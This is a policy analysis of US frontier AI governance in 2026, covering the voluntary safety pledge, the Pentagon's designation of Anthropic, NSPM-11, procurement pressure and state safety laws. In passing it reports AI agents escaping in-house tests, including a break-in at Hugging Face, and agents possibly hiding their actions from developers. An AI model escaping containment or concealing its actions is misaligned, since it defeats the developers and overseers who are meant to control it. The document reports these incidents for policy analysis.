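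There is also some evidence that companies act on their own findings. The public knows about many of the escapes because developers disclosed them. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its latest model after in-house tests found safety risks. Altman also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was under heavy public pressure at the time, so these decisions don't show what it would do without that pressure.

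Supporters also see the pledge as a first step that still allows for legislation. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start", although they want different things to follow. If the companies spend a year trying controls and audits, Congress could keep those that work and drop the rest. Sacks treated the pledge as closer to a finished result, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. He also defended it as better than an international agreement he doesn't expect to happen.

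Londoño (2026), in the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the pledge "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

### The case against

Toby Walsh of the UNSW AI Institute in Sydney asked, "What other trillion-dollar industry marks its own homework?" David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the pledge vague.

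Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected more broadly, telling NPR that the only way to reduce the harm to Americans is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions while the public bears the harm. The employees who signed the July letter were worried about the same race. The Joint Commitment helps a little, because six competitors have promised the same steps, but it doesn't change the consequences for a company that quietly does less than the others.

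On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported evidence for Pascal's view. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, OpenAI staff had warned about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and executives pressed for faster testing without the proper security checks. OpenAI had set up a board safety committee in 2024, so at least one signatory had something like the fourth commitment in place and still had the kind of failure the pledge is meant to prevent. It's unclear whether the warnings reached that committee. If they didn't, the pledge's requirement that auditors report directly to directors might have helped.

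Board committees also vary in power. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so if a director orders an expensive delay, he can vote that director out at the next election.

The US nuclear power industry provides an answer to Walsh's question. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear power companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It keeps its ratings of plants confidential, yet many researchers credit it with making the plants safer. But it is backed by a federal regulator that can shut a plant down, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. AI companies have adopted similar self-inspection, but without the threat of a shutdown or higher insurance costs.

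Lawsuits may push AI companies to police themselves. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If a court held a developer liable for what its agent did, other developers would have a financial reason to take their audits seriously. But such cases take years, and a company can settle without any ruling on whether its controls were adequate.

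### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the signing. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC would head it. By December, Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, was its chair. The vice chairs were Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

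Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. That agency supervises the board that inspects financial auditors, so he knows the kind of auditing rules that the Joint Commitment lacks. But the group is a White House task force, so it can't impose duties on companies without authorisation from Congress. Of its member agencies, Ferguson's commission has the most obvious power over what companies tell their customers.

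The Force's first action followed an Anthropic test in which a model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the Force had adopted a charter and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Incident reporting is not among the four commitments, so the Force has already asked for more than the companies signed up to. No published penalty backed the warning.

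On 3 December the Force and the six companies met and agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, took part. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges stayed voluntary.

### What an outsider could check in February 2027

All the deadlines will have passed by 1 February 2027. The right-hand column below lists questions that a reporter, customer or congressional aide could ask each company then.

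| Due | What each company agreed to do | What to check in February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads the team, and to whom that person reports |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, and what other work it does for the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap is public and includes dates |
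| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whether the company has published the standards, or the auditor confirms that they exist |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check that the company is complying | Whether the committee met, and who sits on it |

The roadmap is the easiest to check because the companies agreed to announce it. They could meet the other four deadlines without telling the public anything. Public companies normally report how often their board committees met, but Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia usually don't do so until the spring. In February an outsider would probably have to rely on the word of the companies or the White House.

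A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor has not started work, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Early results are unlikely because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably use to judge the controls. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so all six could pass their audits by meeting different requirements. If the companies publish the standards, outsiders can at least compare them, for example to see which ones require a company to halt a test when an agent escapes.

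The board deadline is the weakest because the companies agreed only to "aim" to hold the meeting, so missing it would not strictly break their promise.

None of this would show an outsider whether the controls work. Better evidence would be whether the company's alarms catch the next escape within minutes or the owner of the system the agent entered notices it first. If victims keep finding these incidents before developers do, the controls are failing, even if auditors report that they work.

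The Force's own behaviour will also be informative. Its 120-day deadline, counted from mid-October, falls in mid-February. If one of the six companies has no auditor by then, Clayton could name it publicly, which a company selling to cautious businesses would want to avoid. If he says nothing, the companies will learn that they can miss a deadline without consequences.

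## Whether developers may limit government use of their models

The Joint Commitment of September 2026 made developers responsible for what their models do. Seven months earlier, the Pentagon had declared one of those developers, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop two limits on military use of its model, Claude. The dispute matters for safety testing because it showed developers how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its demands.

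### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

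In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The limits were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or switch off a model that the Pentagon had installed.

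On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February, he gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept it. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

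OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the same time. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so the memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI's contract allows.

### What the designation does in law

The Pentagon used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

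| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, as the appeals court reads it |
| Effect on Anthropic | Bars it from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Removes Claude from the Pentagon's systems, including where contractors supply it |
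| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Latest ruling | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Both designations are narrower than the ban Hegseth announced. Under the 2010 law, a contractor could not build Claude into a weapons system but could still use it for its own payroll. The government has conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with Anthropic.

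Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that global supply chains had left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation of Anthropic under this law unprecedented. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes the 2018 provision as rarely used. The California judge, Rita Lin, compared the designation to the government's listing of a company as a "Chinese military company" and of groups as foreign terrorist organisations.

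### The case for the government

If a contract with Anthropic forbids a lawful operation, company managers who do not answer to voters have taken over part of a decision that belongs to the elected president and Congress. If several suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, commanders would also have to check which model they could use for each mission. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

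Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, gave two examples of the practical problem. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael feared the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

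The D.C. Circuit accepted much of the argument. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer to Anthropic's point that it has no "kill switch". The judges wrote that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". They held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's good intentions.

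Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on.

All this is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which nobody disputes it may do and which Amodei repeatedly offered to help with. But it is a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from other companies' military work. The government's best answer is that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from products that contractors supply. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael had not raised the problem in his memo justifying the designation. The D.C. Circuit thought Hegseth could make "a clean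 break" instead of examining every contractor's uses of Claude.

### The case for Anthropic

A developer has tested its model more than its customers have, and may know of failures that they don't. If it believes that the model will sometimes pick the wrong target, refusing to sell it for selecting targets is ordinary caution. This argument supports Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on surveillance, where the company was also objecting to gaps in the law. Congress could close such a gap for every supplier, but a contract covers only one supplier's product, and the Pentagon can turn to another.

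Anthropic does not need to be right about surveillance to win the argument about punishment. It refused openly, before the deadline, and was willing to lose the contract. Lin found strong evidence that the government went further because Anthropic had criticised it in public:

- The same limits had been in place for two years without any recorded concern about supply chain risk.
- Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.
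- His announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".
- Michael wrote his four-page risk memo three days after that announcement, and it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair hearing and misused the 2010 law. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

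The D.C. Circuit had already been less receptive, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. In September the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

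The two courts disagree less about the statutes than it seems. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. They do disagree about motive, and some evidence supports each view. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, so its refusal must have been the trigger. But the refusal does not explain why Hegseth tried to ban all business with the company, or why the risk memo emphasized its statements to the press. The Pentagon would probably have dropped Anthropic even if Amodei had kept quiet, but it is much less clear that it would have tried to stop Anthropic's other customers from doing business with it.

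Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as targeting deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" limits, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same threat. Anthropic's supporters in court included retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities.

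On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law stays in force until the court does so.

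### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, while both cases were under way. It replaced a Biden memorandum on AI in national security and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work.

In its most important demand on suppliers, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Agencies must also ensure that no company can significantly change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors.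 An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year if it needs the supplier, but must report the waiver to the White House within 30 days.

Several accounts describe this as a ban on usage limits. Klare (2026) writes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that it requires agencies to end AI programmes with unauthorised corporate provisions. The text is narrower, covering what a company is able to do to a system rather than which uses its contract forbids, and it does not contain the phrase "all lawful uses". By Lin's account, Anthropic could not block or alter an installed model, so a supplier with Anthropic's two usage limits could argue that it complies. The government could reply that a contractual ban prevents use as effectively as a technical block. In any case, Hegseth's January instruction already requires the "any lawful use" clause in Pentagon contracts.

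The memorandum also prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which covers less than Anthropic's limit because some mass surveillance may be lawful. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its existing directive on autonomous weapons. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, says that the memorandum does not settle who decides what counts as lawful, and wants Congress to set the limits. In the same article, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts whether people will trust this administration to apply the memorandum's rules on accountability.

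The memorandum's testing has a different purpose from the review under the June 2 order. Agencies must check that the systems they adopt are secure, reliable and controllable, whether or not the model is new or about to go on public sale. The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods to the White House. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and for joint attack exercises with willing companies. A developer that never joins the voluntary framework can therefore still face government tests if it wants to sell to these agencies.

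The memorandum tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, which the Pentagon had already begun to do. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* notes that in May the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. These are separate from the testing agreements that CAISI signed that month. With eight suppliers, no single company can easily insist on its own limits. But the agreements weaken the case for the designation, since they suggest the Pentagon could replace Claude simply by buying other models.

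### Procurement and "voluntary" testing

The June 2 order rules out requiring a licence for new models, but the government can demand things as a customer that it can't demand as a regulator. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) describes three ways federal purchasing could make the review compulsory in practice. Congress could require it for products that agencies buy. The White House could write it into purchasing rules, as it did with the requirements of its order against "woke AI", which the Energy Department has turned into a contract clause that also binds subcontractors. Or individual agencies could favour companies that take part in the review, without any general rule.

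Suppose two companies offer an agency a tool for finding flaws in its software, and only one tool uses a model the NSA has reviewed. The official choosing between them can't test either model's hacking ability and doesn't want to be blamed for a disaster, so the reviewed model has an advantage. If this happens often enough, every company that wants federal business will volunteer for review. Developers that don't sell to the government themselves also face this pressure, because contractors pass their obligations on to suppliers. Tillipman points out that the government's security checks for cloud services began as guidance and soon became a practical condition of selling to agencies.

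The Anthropic dispute shows how expensive it can be to displease a government customer. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation does not require contractors to go that far.

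But Anthropic refused to allow a use of its model, not a test of it. It let the Pentagon evaluate each new version of Claude and kept briefing officials about Mythos after the designation. The case is therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen to a developer that declined a review. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could make declining riskier, because officials might say they can't trust an unexamined model in their systems. That argument works only against a company whose model is in those systems or could end up there through a contractor.

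Procurement probably makes it very hard for developers with large defence or federal businesses to refuse to cooperate, but puts much less pressure on a company that sells mainly to consumers. All the leading American developers want government work, so few of them are in that position. They also have other reasons to cooperate, such as influencing the rules and preventing a compulsory system, and their participation alone doesn't show which reason matters most.

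Calls for bids and contracts would be better evidence. If agencies award bidders points for taking part in the review, or require it in their contracts, the review is voluntary only for companies willing to give up those sales. Losing bidders can ask agencies to explain their decisions, which might reveal an unwritten preference. Comparing developers with and without federal contracts would also help. If both groups submit their models equally often, procurement is probably not the main reason they do so. The strongest evidence of pressure would be a message in which an official links a company's contract to its cooperation in testing, much as Hegseth linked Anthropic's future to a contract clause in February.

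## Whether states may set their own safety rules

Federal agencies can put pressure on developers they buy from, but no federal law requires developers to publish how they handle the risks of their models. California has required this of the largest developers since 1 January 2026, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Trump and his allies in Congress have been trying to stop states from regulating AI since before either law existed.

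### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a clause in Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed on 22 May 2025. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years, with no federal safety rule in their place. To fit the Senate's rules for budget bills, Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a funding condition that would have required states to suspend their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new federal money.

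Officials of both parties objected to the ban. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress against it in May, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, did so in June. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it and moved to strike the clause. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

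The vote margin overstates opposition to preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, because even Cruz voted to remove the clause once his deal had collapsed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that supporters tried again later that year through the annual defence bill but failed after broad bipartisan pushback.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder one, SB 53. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country.

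An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the text with one modelled on California's law and removed the ban on risky deployments.

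The table compares the two laws with the federal voluntary framework. The state columns draw on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Nobody; developers of closed models can volunteer |
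| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Nothing known |
| What officials receive privately | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | Up to 30 days' access to the model |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None known |
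| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2026 |

In its safety framework, a large developer explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to prevent one, and how it protects the model's weights from theft. Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal law used the same numbers as the threshold for blocking a model, but neither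 state can block a model on that ground.

New York's law comes closer to registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed its ownership statement and paid its share of enforcement costs, and it can owe $1,000 for each day it fails to file. But officials don't assess the model before accepting the statement. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's act, unlike California's, has no provision protecting employees who report dangers.

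### What the two laws catch and miss

Under both laws, a company writes its own safety framework, just as it sets its own standards under the Joint Commitment. But under the laws, a state attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its framework. In California, for example, a company breaks the law if it publishes a promise to run a certain test before release and then skips that test. A $1 million fine is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, but a public lawsuit could embarrass it, and its customers would learn what it had skipped.

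The laws also require large developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally, which the June 2 order does not. This matters because the escapes of 2026 happened during in-house testing. Even so, it isn't clear that OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the laws' categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the damage was small. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents might fit this category, depending on what they did to hide their actions.

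Even a reportable incident may not become public, because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. They instead plan annual summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

The threshold of 10^26 operations leaves a bigger gap. By Kaplan's figures, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. If his totals include all the later training that the state laws count, Anthropic did not have to publish a risk report for those models, though it may have done so anyway. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

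### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after both attempts in Congress had failed. In the text, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he objects that state laws create 50 different regimes, force ideological bias into models, and sometimes regulate business outside the state's borders. His example of bias is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that put protected groups at a disadvantage. He gave federal agencies these tasks:

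- The Justice Department had until 10 January 2026 to form an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful answers, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- By the same date, Commerce was to make states on the list ineligible for certain leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
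- All agencies were to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no conflicting AI law or that signed a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.
- The Federal Trade Commission had until 11 March to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful answers.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of Commerce's list.

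The last task bears most directly on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both are mainly reporting and disclosure laws.

The order makes exceptions for child safety, data centres and other computing infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI, but these limit only the legislation that Trump asked his advisers to draft. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from putting one on its list.

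### Why an order cannot override state law

The Constitution ranks itself, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Executive orders are not on that list, so an order can override a state law only if it rests on a power the president already has. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not displace Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though he was trying to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Trump tacitly accepts this limit in his order, which calls for a national standard made "with the Congress".

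SB 53 therefore took effect on schedule, three weeks after Trump signed the order. Each of the order's indirect routes depends on another law, and some of those laws are of little help to the administration.

The task force can argue that a state is regulating interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although nearly all the farms were elsewhere. Under that ruling, a state law can have large effects in other states without being unconstitutional. The government would have a stronger case if it could show that a state was favouring its own companies, but neither safety law appears to do so.

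The First Amendment may offer a better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation, because it forced them to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could similarly object to being forced to give an opinion on whether its model might cause a catastrophe. California would answer that it requires a summary of tests and procedures, which is more like the safety information a chemical plant provides. The state's position looks stronger on the incident reports, which are factual and confidential, than on the published risk assessments.

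The Federal Communications Commission would first have to find a statute that lets it regulate AI models. A federal appeals court ruled in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the commission can't override state rules in an area where it has no power to regulate. A policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission could influence a judge but would not itself bind the states.

### Grants and lawsuits

Funding conditions avoid some of these problems because a state can refuse the money. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. On 30 June 2026, more than three months after the order's deadline, the official in charge told a House hearing that guidance on about $20 billion in delayed money would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early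 September, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that state officials had mixed feelings about a new policy notice and that further guidance was not imminent.

California has already faced a similar choice over internet rules. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that Newsom had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant, and that accepting it would bar the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. The grant's terms did not concern AI, but they show how much a state could give up by contract without a vote in Congress. States could challenge such terms in court, because an agency may attach only the conditions Congress has allowed.

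Colorado had already repealed its algorithmic discrimination law, the state law the administration most liked to cite, when a federal proposal singled it out in July, as Sequeira (2026) recounts in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

In August the Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the department's filing as a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. The case is not about frontier safety, but it shows the administration supporting a developer against a state law that has little to do with the global AI race.

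Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, filing separate but coordinated suits in their own states' courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, they accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. They rely on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, not on AI laws, so overriding every state AI law would not necessarily end these cases.

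In November the Justice Department announced a task force on AI misuse. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and be its main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

### The March framework and the bills that followed

In the legislative proposal that Trump had ordered, released on 20 March 2026, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, zoning for data centres, and rules on their own use of AI. But they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which the White House considers inherently interstate and tied to foreign policy and national security. Read literally, this would end most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act,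 including their duties on models used internally.

*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the framework is not binding. Newsom's spokesperson told the Daily Herald that Trump was again trying to "gut laws in California that keep our residents safe".

Two days earlier, Blackburn had published her own draft of a national framework, the "Trump America AI Act". The law firm Alston & Bird found it generally in line with the White House's priorities, with notable differences on copyright and developers' liability. Blackburn had led the vote against the moratorium, and her draft suggests that she had objected mainly to the moratorium's terms.

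Later proposals offered more federal regulation in return for displacing state law:

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal safety rule in return | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate removed it 99–1 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and others that impose "undue burdens" | No new regulator; existing agencies and industry standards | Recommendation only |
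| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws "targeting the development of AI models", for three years | Disclosure of catastrophic risks, and audits twice a year | Not law |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care, and a power to block unsafe models | Not law |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft two days after Trump signed the June 2 order. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would stop states from both passing and enforcing the laws it covers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption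 of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On frontier safety alone, the June draft would probably be stronger than the state laws, because neither state requires regular outside audits. Opponents can reply that the federal duties might prove weak in practice, and that the states would have lost the power to respond. The three-year limit reduces that risk, but three years is a long time in AI. The September draft, which Stan describes, would offer the most in return for the states' lost power, since no state has a general power to block an unsafe model.

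### One national rule or fifty

Developers train a model once and sell it everywhere, so they can't easily build a different one for each state. The strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. *White House Issues Executive Order to Establish National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from the homeland security news site HSToday, reports the administration's count of more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, from the R Street Institute, supports a single federal standard for economic and geopolitical reasons.

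The number of bills is weak evidence of a burden, because most bills never become law and many concern subjects such as deepfakes or hiring. New York rewrote its frontier safety act to match California's. A company subject to both can publish one safety framework and one report per model, and meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Davis Polk advises developers to reuse their California procedures in New York. The revenue threshold also exempts most of the startups that Trump's order mentions.

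The patchwork argument is more persuasive when applied to future laws. New York's regulator could add requirements that California lacks, and a third state could revive the ban on deployment that Hochul dropped. California's legislature also saw the appeal of a single rule, since SB 53 overrides rules that cities and counties adopted from 2025 onwards on frontier developers' catastrophic risks. But SB 53 replaced those rules with a state law, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have overridden state laws without setting a federal standard.

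Defenders of state law emphasise that difference. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes a state-led approach that has developed without federal legislation. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticises the March framework for giving few details. If Congress overrode SB 53 and then failed to agree on a replacement, developers would return to voluntary promises. Congress can also learn from state laws which duties work before imposing them nationally.

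States are still poorly placed to regulate frontier AI safety alone. They lack the NSA's classified knowledge, so they can't judge a model's hacking ability as well as federal testers can, and they can't negotiate with China. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A national law could cover these gaps and still let states add their own duties, as federal law does in many areas of consumer protection.

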